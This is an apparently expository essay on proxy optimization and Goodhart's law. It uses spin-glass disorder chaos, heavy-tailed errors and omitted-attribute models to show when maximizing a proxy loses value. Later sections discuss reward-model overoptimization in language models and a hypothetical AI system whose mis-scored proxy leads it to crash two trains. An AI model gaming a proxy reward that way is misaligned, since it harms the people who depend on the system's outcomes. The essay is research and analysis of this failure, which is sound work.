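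Chen and Sen's proof takes one option for each function and considers the highest possible sum of their values when the two options must have a given overlap. Without that restriction, the highest sum is twice the maximum. If every pair with an overlap beyond some small ε falls short of that by a fixed fraction, the two maximizers can't be such a pair. Chen and Sen then used Chatterjee's identity in the opposite direction from the one above, deducing from the unrelated locations that the maximum is superconcentrated.

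The same argument applies to options merely close to the maximum. Chen and Panchenko (2017), in *Disorder chaos in some diluted spin glass models*, proved a result of this kind for two problems. One is to satisfy as many random conditions on N yes-or-no variables as possible. The other is to split a sparse random network into equal halves with as many links as possible between them. If someone redraws even a small fixed proportion of the conditions or links, every near-best solution of the old problem is almost perpendicular to every near-best solution of the new one. This holds with overwhelming probability when N is large and there are enough conditions or links per variable.

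The near-best points of the two functions are perpendicular only if "near-best" is defined strictly. In the standard pair, a tolerance wider than 1 − ρ would make the proxy's maximizer near-best for both functions, and a point can't be perpendicular to itself. Someone who finds only an approximate maximum of the proxy, within a narrower tolerance, will still end up at an unrelated location.

### Many unrelated near-best options

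When ρ = 0.99, the proxy's maximizer has about 99% of the target's maximum value, but in high enough dimension, disorder chaos makes it almost perpendicular to the target's maximizer. So the target has a near-best option that is unrelated to its best one.

Repeating this with fresh noise produces more near-best options. Two proxies that each have correlation 0.99 with the target, and have independent errors, have correlation 0.98 with each other. Because that is also below 1, their maximizers are almost perpendicular to each other as well as to the target's. A hundred such proxies yield a hundred mutually unrelated options, each worth about 99% of the best. These options exist in the target whether or not anyone builds a proxy to find them. Chen and Panchenko used the same reasoning to show that the problems they studied have near-best solutions whose number grows exponentially with N, all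 almost perpendicular to one another. Their argument extends to exponentially many solutions because the chance of an exception in their theorem is exponentially small.

In the quadratic model, the eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix follow a semicircular distribution, and about 1.9% of them are above 90% of the top one. Their eigenvectors are mutually perpendicular options with at least 90% of the maximum value. There are about 19 of them when N = 1,000 and almost 19,000 when N = 1,000,000. Any mixture of them that lies on the sphere also has at least 90% of the maximum value. The estimate based on Bun and colleagues' formula suggests that, with ρ = 0.9 and N = 1,000,000, the proxy's maximizer combines at least 500 of the target's eigenvectors, because none of them accounts for more than about 0.2% of its squared length.

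High dimension alone doesn't make the two maximizers unrelated. *Disorder chaos and multiple valleys in spin glasses* (Chatterjee, 2009) gives the example of a target that sums independent contributions from N yes-or-no choices. Almost all pairs of options have nearly independent values, as they do in the quadratic model. But any near-best option must agree with the best one on nearly every choice, because each important disagreement lowers the value and no other choice can offset the loss.

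He contrasted this with the quadratic function restricted to strings of +1 and −1, which physicists call the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. He proved that the number of nearly perpendicular, near-best strings in this model grows without bound, but his rates are extremely slow. He took the number to be (ln N)^(1/8) and let each string fall short of the maximum by a fraction (ln N)^(−1/8). If N were Avogadro's number, these formulas would give fewer than two strings, each with about 40% of the maximum value. He noted that these rates may not be the best possible.

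### How near is near-best?

So far, "near-best" has meant a small percentage below the maximum. Physicists tend to expect something stronger, that there are unrelated options whose shortfall is small even compared with σ, the standard deviation of a single option's value. In the quadratic model with N = 1,000,000, the maximum is about 1,400σ, so an option 1% below it is about 14σ short.

Chatterjee showed that the stronger property implies disorder chaos, but not vice versa. His counterexample is a table with n rows and n columns of independent standard normal numbers. An option consists of one number from each row, and its value is their sum divided by √n. The best option takes the largest number in every row. The variance of its value equals the variance of the largest number in a single row and shrinks like 1/ln n, while the value of any fixed option has variance 1. The function is therefore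 superconcentrated and, by the equivalence, chaotic.

Suppose an option differs from the best one in at least a quarter of the rows. In each of those rows, it loses at least the gap between the row's two largest numbers, which is typically around 1/√(ln n). These losses add up to at least a constant times √(n/ln n), which grows without bound while σ stays at 1. With n = 1,000, choosing the second-largest number in every row gives an option that differs from the best one in every row and has about 91% of the best one's value, but falls short of it by about 9σ.

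The maximizer is unstable even though no unrelated option comes within a standard deviation of the best. When the values change slightly, the largest number changes in one row after another until few of the original picks are left, without any jump to a distant option. Chatterjee found this surprising because chaos is usually explained by competition between distant peaks of almost equal height.

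He also built a function that has unrelated near-best options but no chaos. Its options fall into n separate regions with unrelated values. Each option in a region is a string of n yes-or-no choices whose contributions add up. One region is slightly favored. As n grows, its advantage shrinks toward zero as a share of the overall maximum, so the best option in every other region comes very close to that maximum in percentage terms. But the advantage grows relative to the random variation between regions, so the maximizer is almost always in the favored region. A proxy from the standard pair favors the same region. With ρ = 0.9, its maximizer agrees with the target's on about 86% of the choices, however large n becomes.

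## When do the maximizers stay close?

Some functions keep the same maximizers under a small change, however many dimensions they have. In the standard model of an ordinary magnet, called a ferromagnet, an option is a long list of yes-or-no choices. Each pair of neighbouring choices adds a positive amount to the value if the two match and subtracts it if they differ. The best options are all yes and all no, whatever the amounts are. A proxy that gets every amount slightly wrong but keeps them positive therefore has the same maximizers.

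Disorder chaos usually comes from competition between near-best options, and an option that loses first place may still be a local maximum. In *A Simple Approach to the Complexity of Mean Field Ising Spin Glasses*, McKenna and Wu (2026) studied random polynomials on strings of +1 and −1. They counted the strings that are local maxima of both the old function and the new one, meaning that changing any single entry improves neither. If every term multiplies four or more entries, the average number of these strings grows exponentially with N at any fixed positive correlation between the two functions. If every term multiplies two or three, there are probably none once the correlation is below some threshold. Local maxima can therefore survive a change that reorders them, although McKenna and Wu caution that any given one may be unlikely to survive so large a change.

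The two maximizers should stay close if something favors one region strongly enough to rule out the others. A component shared by the target and the proxy can do this.

### A shared component

A buyer's true valuation and the buyer's score might both subtract the price, which the buyer knows exactly. To represent such a component in the quadratic model, add the same linear function to the target and the proxy:

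H(x) = ½xᵀAx + h(x₁ + … + x_N),

P(x) = ½xᵀBx + h(x₁ + … + x_N).

The correlation ρ now refers to the random parts only. On the sphere of radius √N, the sum of the coordinates can't exceed N, and the random part's maximum is also about N. If h = 1, the separate maxima of the shared component and the random part are therefore about equal.

Chen and Sen found the limiting overlap for a whole family of such functions. Write the covariance between the random part's values at two options with overlap u as Nξ(u). As N grows, the overlap between the two maximizers settles at a value u that satisfies

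u = L²(ρξ′(u) + h²),

where ξ′ is the derivative of ξ, and L is a number that depends on ξ and h. In the quadratic model, ξ(u) = u²/2, so ξ′(u) = u, and L² = 1/(1 + h²). The equation becomes u(1 + h²) = ρu + h², and its solution is

overlap = h² / (1 + h² − ρ).

We can get the value retained from their formula for the limiting maximum, which is √(1 + h²) per coordinate for both functions. The derivative of the maximum with respect to h is the sum of the maximizer's coordinates, so that sum is h/√(1 + h²) per coordinate. The shared component is h times that sum, so it contributes h²/√(1 + h²) per coordinate, and the random part contributes the remaining 1/√(1 + h²).

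At the proxy's maximizer, the shared component is worth the same to the target as to the proxy. The target's random part averages ρ times the proxy's, as in the standard pair. The target's value is therefore (ρ + h²)/√(1 + h²) per coordinate. The target still averages zero over the sphere, so dividing by its maximum gives

value retained = (ρ + h²) / (1 + h²).

With ρ = 0.9, the two formulas give:

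| Strength h | Share of the maximum from the shared component | Overlap | Value retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Going from h = 0 to h = 0.5 takes the two maximizers from perpendicular to about 44 degrees apart, but raises the value retained by only two percentage points. The reason is easier to see if we rewrite the formulas as

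overlap = h² / (h² + (1 − ρ)),

value lost = (1 − ρ) / (1 + h²).

The overlap depends on how h² compares with 1 − ρ, which is 0.1 here, while the value lost depends on how h² compares with 1. At h² = 0.1, the overlap is already 0.5, but the loss has only fallen from 10% to 9.1%. A more accurate proxy reaches the same overlap at a smaller h, such as h = 0.1 when ρ = 0.99.

This happens because the random part is close to its maximum at many points, so choosing among them loses little value. With h = 0.5, the random part at the target's maximizer is about 11% below its maximum, and the shared component is larger in return. The same tradeoff, in the same direction, determines the proxy's maximizer, so the two maximizers are in the same area.

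The overlap also tends to 1 as ρ tends to 1 for any fixed h above zero, so the jump that defines disorder chaos disappears. Chatterjee's identity then implies that the variance of the maximum can no longer be unusually small. The squared overlap, averaged over all ρ from 0 to 1, is h²/(1 + h²), so the variance of the maximum is 1% of a single option's variance at h = 0.1 and 50% at h = 1. Chen and Sen proved more generally that the variance of the maximum grows in proportion to N when there is a shared component, and that its fluctuations become normal.

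### The proxy can mismeasure the linear part too

The shared component in this model is linear, and the proxy gets it exactly right. To see which of these matters, replace the sum of the coordinates by a random linear function a·x, where the entries of a are independent standard normal draws. At the target's maximizer,

(μI − A)x = ha,

where I is the identity matrix and μ is the number that gives x the right length. The proxy's maximizer solves the same equation with B in place of A and its own linear coefficients b in place of a. Each maximizer is proportional to its own linear coefficients, so if a and b have correlation ρ instead of being equal, the limiting overlap is simply multiplied by ρ:

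overlap = ρh² / (1 + h² − ρ).

With ρ = 0.9 and h = 1, this is 0.82. The target and proxy again form a standard pair, with the same correlation in every part, so the value retained is exactly 0.90. Without the linear part, the overlap would fall to zero and nothing else would change. The exact agreement raised the value retained, while the maximizers stayed close mainly because of the linear part, which adds a single broad hill to the landscape.

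Similar behavior occurs on strings of +1 and −1. In *Disorder Chaos in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model with External Field*, Chen (2013) let the strength of the shared component vary randomly across coordinates, with the same strengths in both functions. He drew one string for each function, with higher-valued strings more likely, rather than taking the maximizers. For any ρ strictly between 0 and 1, the overlap settles at a single value, and the chance of a deviation of any given size shrinks exponentially with N. On strings, that value has no simple formula, but an equation determines it.

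*Disorder Chaos in Short-Range, Diluted, and Lévy Spin Glasses* (Chen, Kim and Sen, 2024) summarizes physicists' rule of thumb, which is based on symmetry. If reversing every sign leaves the value unchanged, the overlap after a small change should be near zero. If the symmetry is broken, for example by a shared linear component, the overlap should be near some other value.

### Number of peaks and curvature

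A strong enough linear component removes the competing peaks altogether. Belius, Černý and colleagues (2021), in *Triviality of the geometry of mixed p-spin spherical Hamiltonians with external field*, proved that if

h² > ξ″(1) − ξ′(1),

where ξ″ is the second derivative of ξ, the function almost certainly has only one maximum, one minimum and no other critical points when N is large. (A critical point is a place where the slope is zero, so saddles count as well as peaks.) In the quadratic model the right-hand side is zero, so any fixed positive h leaves a single peak.

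But the maximizers can be far apart even when there is only one peak. At h = 0.1 the quadratic model has a single peak, yet the overlap in the table is only 0.09 because the peak is almost flat. Using the limiting values at the maximizer, we calculate that turning 30 degrees away from it in the flattest direction lowers the value by about 0.009% of the maximum at h = 0.1, compared with about 1.5% at h = 1. Even a small error in the proxy is therefore enough to move the maximizer a long way at h = 0.1. Belius and colleagues noted that the peak flattens like this whenever h decreases towards the threshold.

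Below the threshold, a shared component can leave part of the jump in place. Suppose we add some degree-four terms to the quadratic model, so that

ξ(u) = u²/2 + u⁴/24.

The new terms supply only one-thirteenth of the random part's variance, but they raise the threshold for h from 0 to 1/√3, or about 0.58. With h = 0.2, the average number of critical points grows like e^(0.11N), according to the formula of Belius and colleagues. We can calculate from Chen and Sen's equations that the overlap tends to (3h²)^(1/3) as ρ tends to 1 from below. For h = 0.2 this is 0.49, so the maximizers stay at least 60 degrees apart unless the proxy is perfect. In the purely quadratic model, the same shared component would bring them together.

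### Comparing single choices and comparing pairs

The maximizers can also be close by one measure and unrelated by another. For example, suppose each of 1,000 houses in a row is painted black or white. Every neighboring pair has a coefficient J, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The pair adds J to the value if its colors match and subtracts J if they differ. In the best pattern, neighbors match wherever J is positive and differ wherever J is negative.

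If a proxy has its own coefficients, each with a correlation of 0.9 with the corresponding true one, maximizing it retains 90% of the value. Two normal variables with this correlation have the same sign about 86% of the time, so the two best patterns agree on about 86% of the neighbouring pairs. The overlap, again the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, is 0.71.

House by house, the two patterns are almost unrelated. Each disagreement about a pair reverses the colors of all the houses after it, relative to the other pattern. There are about 144 disagreements along the row, so the patterns keep switching between agreeing and disagreeing. The typical overlap between them is about 0.08, and it falls like 1/√N in longer rows. (As in the quadratic model, only the size of the overlap matters, not its sign.)

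Whether the maximizers stay close here depends only on how we describe each pattern. The target has disorder chaos when we describe a pattern by its 1,000 colors, but when we use its list of 999 matches and contrasts instead, the target is a sum of independent contributions with a single peak, like the additive function in the previous section.

The Edwards–Anderson model is the same function on a grid in two or more dimensions. Physicists call the choices sites. A grid has loops, and when a loop has an odd number of negative coefficients, no set of choices maximizes every pair's term at once, so the maximizer is no longer obvious. In three dimensions, finding it is computationally hard.

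*Spin glass phase at zero temperature in the Edwards–Anderson model* (Chatterjee, 2026) proves that the site-by-site overlap also vanishes on grids. A pair of sites r steps apart scores +1 if the target's and the proxy's maximizers agree on whether the two sites match, and −1 if they disagree. If nothing fixes the choices at the edge of the grid, the average score is at most ρ^r in absolute value. With ρ = 0.9, this bound is 0.9 for neighbours and about 0.005 for sites 50 steps apart.

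The proof expands the relation between the two sites as a sum of terms, each involving some of the coefficients. A term has zero weight if its coefficients don't form a path connecting the two sites. To show this, the proof takes the cluster of sites that those coefficients connect to the first site, and reverses the sign of every coefficient on the cluster's border. This leaves the term and the distribution of the coefficients unchanged, but it reverses the whole cluster in the maximizer, so the relation between the two sites changes sign. The term's contributions therefore cancel on average. Every remaining term involves at least r coefficients, and each of them reduces the agreement between target and proxy by a factor of at least ρ.

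The average squared overlap is the average of these counts over all pairs of sites, so in d dimensions it is at most

((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))^d / N.

For ρ = 0.9 and a cube with 100 sites along each edge, this is 0.007, which limits the typical overlap to 0.08. The bound is useful only if the cube's edge is much longer than 1/(1 − ρ) sites, so it implies nothing for the same cube when ρ = 0.99.

Chen and colleagues extended the result to sparse random networks, where each site interacts with only a few others. Their bound falls much more slowly as N grows, because sites joined by a path in such a network are never many steps apart. With ρ = 0.9 and an average of three neighbours per site, N would have to grow by a factor of about 10^22 to reduce the bound tenfold.

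### Why neighbouring pairs keep their relation

In the Edwards–Anderson model, by contrast, Chatterjee proved in 2009 that the average overlap between neighbouring pairs stays above a positive constant at any positive correlation. The constant depends only on the correlation and the number of neighbours per site, so it doesn't shrink as the grid grows.

His proof uses the variance of the maximum. The variance of a fixed option's value is the number of neighbouring pairs, and the covariance between two options' values is that number times their pair overlap, so the curve C(ρ) in his identity is the average pair overlap in this model. He showed that the variance of the maximum is at least a fixed share of a single option's variance, so the area under the curve is positive. The guaranteed share is small, about 0.2% for a cubic grid, so the theorem rules out zero overlap but doesn't show that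 the overlap is substantial.

*Absence of Disorder Chaos for Ising Spin Glasses on Z^d* (Arguin and Hanson, 2019) gives a local reason for the maximizers to stay close. Suppose one pair's coefficient is larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other coefficients at one of its two sites. The maximizer must arrange this pair so that it contributes positively to the value, because otherwise reversing that site would raise it. If the coefficients change little enough, this one stays dominant, so the pair keeps its arrangement however much the maximizer changes elsewhere on the grid.

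Such pairs aren't rare. On a square grid with normal coefficients, the chance that a given coefficient at a site outweighs the other three combined is exactly 1 in 12. The remaining pairs can't cancel this agreement on average. Once the coefficients are fixed, two independently disturbed versions of them yield independent maximizers, so the average agreement on each remaining pair is a square and can't be negative. For small disturbances, the argument of Arguin and Hanson therefore guarantees a pair overlap of nearly 0.08. They conjecture a much larger overlap in two dimensions, with almost all pairs keeping their relation if the disturbance is small enough.

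The site and pair results are compatible because a maximizer can change by reversing whole blocks of sites. Reversing a block preserves every relation inside it and changes only the pairs that cross its border. In the cube with 100 sites along each edge, reversing the half on one side of a flat wall reduces the site overlap to zero but changes only 10,000 of the 2.97 million neighbouring pairs.

The borders are much larger than a flat wall. In a cube with L sites along each edge, a flat wall cuts about L^(d−1) pairs. Chatterjee proved that once the disturbance is large enough that the site overlap vanishes by his theorem, the border contains at least L^(d−1/2) pairs, up to logarithmic factors. He left open whether the pair overlap on a very large grid drops suddenly to some value below 1 as soon as ρ is below 1, or declines gradually.

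Which overlap is stable also depends on where the random coefficients are attached. In the random-field Ising model, they belong to single sites, and matching values at neighbouring sites always contribute more than differing ones. Chatterjee noted that the site overlap is the stable one in this model. In both models, his method establishes stability for the features that carry the random coefficients, because those features determine the covariance between two options.

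### What to check in a particular problem

Whether two options are close depends on which features count. If the buyer of a design wants to reuse parts from the ideal design, each part counts separately. If the buyer cares about which parts are compatible, the relations between parts count, and reversing a large block of choices may hardly matter.

The next step is to look for a smooth component that the proxy measures well and compare its share of the maximum with the proxy's error. In the quadratic model with ρ = 0.9, an exactly measured linear component must supply about 9% of the maximum for an overlap of 0.5, and about 47% for an overlap of 0.9. The figures differ for other functions, and if there are many competing peaks, a weak component may leave the maximizers far apart even when the proxy is almost perfect.

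The proxy's own landscape can also help show whether the maximizers are close. In the standard pair, the target and the proxy are interchangeable, so the target's maximizer has a proxy score of about ρ times the proxy's maximum. With ρ = 0.9, someone can search for options that score around 90% of the maximum. If all of them resemble the top-scoring option in the features that matter, the target's maximizer almost certainly does too. If they are scattered or lie along a broad, flat ridge, the target's maximizer could be close to the top-scoring option or far from it.

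## When does the retained fraction differ from the correlation?

The retained fraction equals ρ under the assumptions of the standard pair. When those assumptions fail, the fraction can be higher than ρ, lower or even negative while the correlation stays high.

### Errors that are rougher or smoother than the target

In the standard pair, the error varies across options in the same way as the target. To relax this, draw a target H and an independent error D on the sphere of radius √N, each with standard deviation √N at every option, and set

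P = ρH + √(1 − ρ²) D.

The correlation at any fixed option is still ρ, but D can now be a different kind of function from H.

Suppose that one of them is a random linear function with weight a in the proxy, and the other is a random quadratic function with weight b. The formula of Chen and Sen puts the proxy's limiting maximum at

√(a² + 2b²)

per coordinate. They also proved that each part's value at the maximizer is the rate at which this maximum grows with that part's weight. The linear function is therefore worth a/√(a² + 2b²) per coordinate there, and the quadratic function is worth 2b/√(a² + 2b²).

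If the target is linear and the error is quadratic, then a = ρ and b = √(1 − ρ²). A linear target's own maximum is 1 per coordinate, so

value retained = ρ / √(2 − ρ²),

which is 0.83 for ρ = 0.9. If the target is quadratic and the error is linear, the weights swap and the target's own maximum is √2. Then

value retained = √2 ρ / √(1 + ρ²),

which is 0.95 for ρ = 0.9.

A rough error supplies more of the winning score than a smooth one because it has more and higher peaks, and a search for the highest score finds places where the error is high. When all functions have the same standard deviation at every option, Chen and Sen's formulas give a maximum per coordinate of 1 for a linear function, 1.41 for a quadratic one, 1.66 for a cubic one and 2.14 for one of degree ten. The error supplies 19% of the winning score in the standard pair, 32% when the target is linear and the error is quadratic,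 and 10% when the target is quadratic and the error is linear.

For ρ = 0.9, the limiting values are:

| Target | Error | Value retained | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Linear | Quadratic | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Linear | Cubic | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Quadratic | Quadratic | 0.90 | 0 |
| Quadratic | Linear | 0.95 | 0 |

In the last row, the smoother error raises the value retained but doesn't move the maximizers closer together. The linear error moves the proxy's maximizer toward a direction unrelated to the target's top eigenvector, but the resulting mixture of eigenvectors still has a high target value.

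For other kinds of independent error, a simple comparison limits the loss. The proxy's maximizer scores at least as high as the target's maximizer, where the error averages zero. Rearranging this gives

value retained ≥ 1 − (√(1 − ρ²)/ρ) × (highest error / highest target value),

with both heights averaged over random draws. For ρ = 0.9, the factor in front is 0.48. This guarantee is weak, but it depends only on the two heights, and it still promises a gain as long as the error's highest peak is less than about twice as high as the target's.

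### Heavy-tailed errors

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

Suppose the buyer has a catalogue of 2^100 designs with normally distributed quality. The score is quality plus an independent error, and its correlation with quality is 0.95. The errors follow Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, so the chance of an error above x falls like 1/x⁴. The best design has a quality of about 11.5, but the largest error is about 10 million. The top-scoring design is therefore almost certainly the one with the largest error, so the buyer does no better than by picking at random, and the value retained is about zero.

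With only 1,000 designs, the largest error would be about 1.7 and the best quality about 3.2, so the same score would still be useful. Someone who tested it on a catalogue this small might not notice the problem.

An error independent of the target can't make the result worse than a blind pick on average, however heavy its tail. The proxy's maximizer scores at least as high as the option with the largest error, and its own error is no larger, so its target value must be at least as high. Because the error is independent of the target, choosing the option with the largest error is a blind pick, and that option's target value averages zero.

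Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a similar result for someone who accepts any option that scores above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average target value of the accepted options returns to the average of all options if three conditions hold:

- The error is independent of the target.
- The error is subexponential, which roughly means that when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
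- The target's tail is lighter than the error's, by a factor that grows faster than the threshold itself.

They call this outcome "catastrophic", although it only means that selection achieves nothing.

They also proved a converse, that the average target value grows without limit as the threshold rises if the independent error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the target has no upper bound. The retained fraction can still shrink to zero. For example, if quality is normal and the chance of an error above x is e^(−x^1.5), we can calculate that the chosen design's quality grows like the cube root of the logarithm of the number of designs. The best available quality grows like the square root of that logarithm, so with more designs to choose from, the buyer gets a better design but a smaller fraction of the best available quality.

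Exponential errors are on the borderline. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, combined them with a target that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Once the threshold is above the target's maximum, raising it further doesn't change the average target value of the accepted options. Each accepted option needs an error large enough to make up the difference, and an exponential error exceeds any required size by the same amount on average. If the average error is 0.1, the correlation is 0.94 and the average target value of the accepted options is 0.90. Measured from the target's overall average of 0.5, the retained fraction is 0.80.

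When power-law errors replaced the exponential ones, the average target value rose at first, then fell back to the level of no selection, while target and proxy became negatively correlated among the top scorers. An option with a low target value needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and power-law errors that are large enough tend to exceed the required size by an amount proportional to that size. The highest scores therefore go to options with lower target values. If the target also follows a power law and has the heavier tail, the highest scores go to options with higher target values, and the correlation among top scorers tends to 1.

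El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for power-law errors is that selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation. This threshold is about half the options when the correlation is 0.9, and still about 14% when it is 0.99.

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in language models, which developers often train on a learned reward with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' outputs. If the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence by very rarely producing outputs with enormous rewards. The penalty therefore doesn't guarantee any improvement in the target.

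Tests of two open reward models found mostly light tails. The rewards that one model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, but its rewards for random sequences of tokens were harder to classify. The tests cover only two fairly small models available at the time, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

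### Errors that depend on the target

Critics of these models object that independence is implausible. People choose a proxy because it tracks the target in familiar circumstances, but it may not track the target at all for unfamiliar options. Smiling faces are a fair sign of happy people, but they would not be in a world full of smiling dolls. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems not to hold in practice and warn that some intuitively obvious ways of weakening the assumption make their positive result false.

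Making a proxy more accurate can reduce the value it retains under strong selection. Suppose each option's score is its target value plus an independent error, where the target is standard normal and the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4. The correlation between score and target is 0.45, and options that score above t have an average target value of at least t/5. If we remove the error from every option whose target value is below −1 or above 1, the correlation rises to 0.52, and the error still averages zero at every level of the target. But as t grows, the average target value of the selected options now approaches 1, because nearly all very high scores come from large errors, and only options with target values between −1 and 1 still have errors.

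The selected options can also be much worse than mediocre. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the target, but a slightly heavier tail at lower levels. As selection becomes stricter, the average target value of the selected options falls without limit, because the highest scores come from the options with the heaviest-tailed errors, which are also the worst options.

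When the error depends on the target, the error's overall tail doesn't determine how much value selection retains. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the target is never below 0 and averages 1, and large errors are most likely when the target is near 0. Selecting for high scores drives the average target value toward 0, and it falls faster when the error's overall tail is lighter. If the smallest possible error is 1 and the chance of an error above x is 1/x², options that score above 100 have an average target value of about 0.0001. If the chance is 1/x³, the average is about 0.000001.

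A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggests how such a dependence might arise. They modeled a recommendation algorithm and a user whose tastes drift toward whatever the algorithm has already shown them. The proxy and the target both measured the user's satisfaction, but the proxy assumed too little drift. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, the correlation between proxy and target was about 0.8. The best setting had a target value of 56,539, but the setting with the highest proxy score had a target value of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems.

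### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studied a different kind of error. In its model, the target increases with each of several attributes of the world, but the proxy increases with only some of them. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, so they can't all be maximized at once.

They proved that if maximizing the proxy leads to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level there. If one were above its minimum, reducing it slightly would free resources, and using them to increase an attribute in the proxy would raise the score. The state then couldn't have been the proxy's maximum.

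One example is a website that ranks content for its users. The designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the target is the sum of the four. The squares of the four levels can't add up to more than 100. If we assume that no level can fall below zero, the best allocation sets each to 5, for a total of 20. Maximizing a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement quality sets those two to about 7.07 each and the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

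The functions here are fixed, so to compare this with the correlation, we have to compute the correlation across a set of options rather than over random draws of the functions. Suppose we pick an allocation at random from those that use all the resources. The average total is about 17.0, so maximizing the proxy does worse than the average random pick. The correlation between the proxy and the target is 0.27, and the retained fraction is −0.94. If the random picks can also leave resources unused, the correlation rises to 0.53 and the retained fraction to 0.09. In both cases, the retained fraction is far below the correlation.

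Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also gave a condition, called compactness, under which omitting attributes from the proxy can cause an arbitrarily large loss of value, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Compactness requires the states that achieve any given target value within the resource limits to form a closed and bounded set.

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the omitted attribute may not be able to fall far. In his example, the target is the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximizing happiness alone gives a total of about 4.25, which is well below the best possible total of about 6.64 but still an improvement if the world started with 2 of each, for a total of 4. The condition is too strong because it excludes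 every target with a lower limit, although proxies can clearly fail for those targets too.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum, and every state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now. In his example, a world that starts with 3 of each falls from a total of 6 to 4.25.

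Neth also points out that the model covers only one kind of proxy, which he calls a subset proxy. Someone who knows all the relevant features but not their weights might instead add the features up. A proxy might also measure something that nobody values but that correlates with what they do value, although Neth shows that parts of the theory can cover this case.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute but may trade them off at the wrong rates, and concludes that they can also fail badly. A state is on the Pareto frontier if no attribute can increase without another decreasing. Every state on the frontier, even the worst one, maximizes some proxy that increases with every attribute.

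For example, suppose the target is 2a + b, the proxy is a + 2b, and a and b are shares of a budget. Along the frontier, where a + b = 1, the target equals 1 + a and the proxy equals 2 − a. Maximizing the proxy sets a to zero, which gives the lowest target value of any way to spend the whole budget, even though the proxy increases with both a and b.

### One wrongly valued option

Cross and colleagues also asked how accurate a proxy must be to rule out the worst outcomes. They started from Eliezer Yudkowsky's thesis that human value is fragile, so that optimizing even a slightly altered version of it would produce a worthless world. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it ever harder drives the target to its minimum, whatever the optimization method. This is a much stronger sense of the word than Kwa and colleagues use.

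In their railway example, an AI system controls two switches at a junction where two trains are approaching. The people in charge prefer both trains to go straight. A single turn causes a delay, and two turns cause a crash. The proxy agrees with them about three of the four states:

| State | Target | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
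| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Maximizing the proxy causes the crash. The average target value is 0.5, so the value retained is (0 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = −1.25. The proxy is right about three of the four states, but its error on the fourth is so large that its correlation with the target across all four is about −0.13.

In a larger junction, the same error would hardly affect the correlation. Suppose the junction has ten switches, and so 1,024 states, with a quarter at each of the four target values. If the proxy matches the target on every state except one crash, which it rates at 1.0, the correlation is about 0.996, but the value retained is still −1.25.

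Cross and colleagues proved that a single error can make a proxy catastrophic in any finite world where the proxy and target both range from 0 to 1, provided that the target isn't constant and never reaches 1. The proxy only needs to give a worst state a score of 1 and be right about every other state. Only a guarantee that requires perfect agreement rules this out. If people consider some states perfect (the target equals 1) and the target takes at least three values, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about all the perfect states and at least one other, so a catastrophe requires more errors when there are more perfect states.

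They then considered worlds with continuously many states, where the target varies continuously between 0 and 1. Suppose a test guarantees that the proxy is within some tolerance of the target, except in a small proportion of randomly sampled states. However strict the tolerance and the proportion are, some catastrophic proxy passes the test. They constructed one by adding a spike to the target at its lowest point, narrow enough for the proxy to pass.

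The error doesn't need to be so extreme. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains that maximizing a proxy can lead to a bad output as long as that output has a higher proxy score than the best one. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a language model produces each of two ordinary outputs 49% of the time and a third output 2% of the time. Their acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the highest-scoring output is the least acceptable. When the outputs are weighted by how often they occur, the correlation is 0.88 and the value retained is about −2.2.

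Where the errors occur can matter more than how many there are. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares proxies that reverse the order of the best outputs with proxies that reverse the order of the worst ones. Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Reversing the top 10% gives the highest score to an output of quality 0.9, so the retained fraction is 0.8. Reversing the bottom 10% still gives the highest score to the best output, so the retained fraction is 1. The correlation is 0.998 in both cases.

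In the railway example, the error was harmful because it moved the worst state, the crash, to the top of the proxy's ranking. If the proxy had rated the crash 0.3 instead of 1.0, the trains would have gone straight.

### Some proxies and typical proxies

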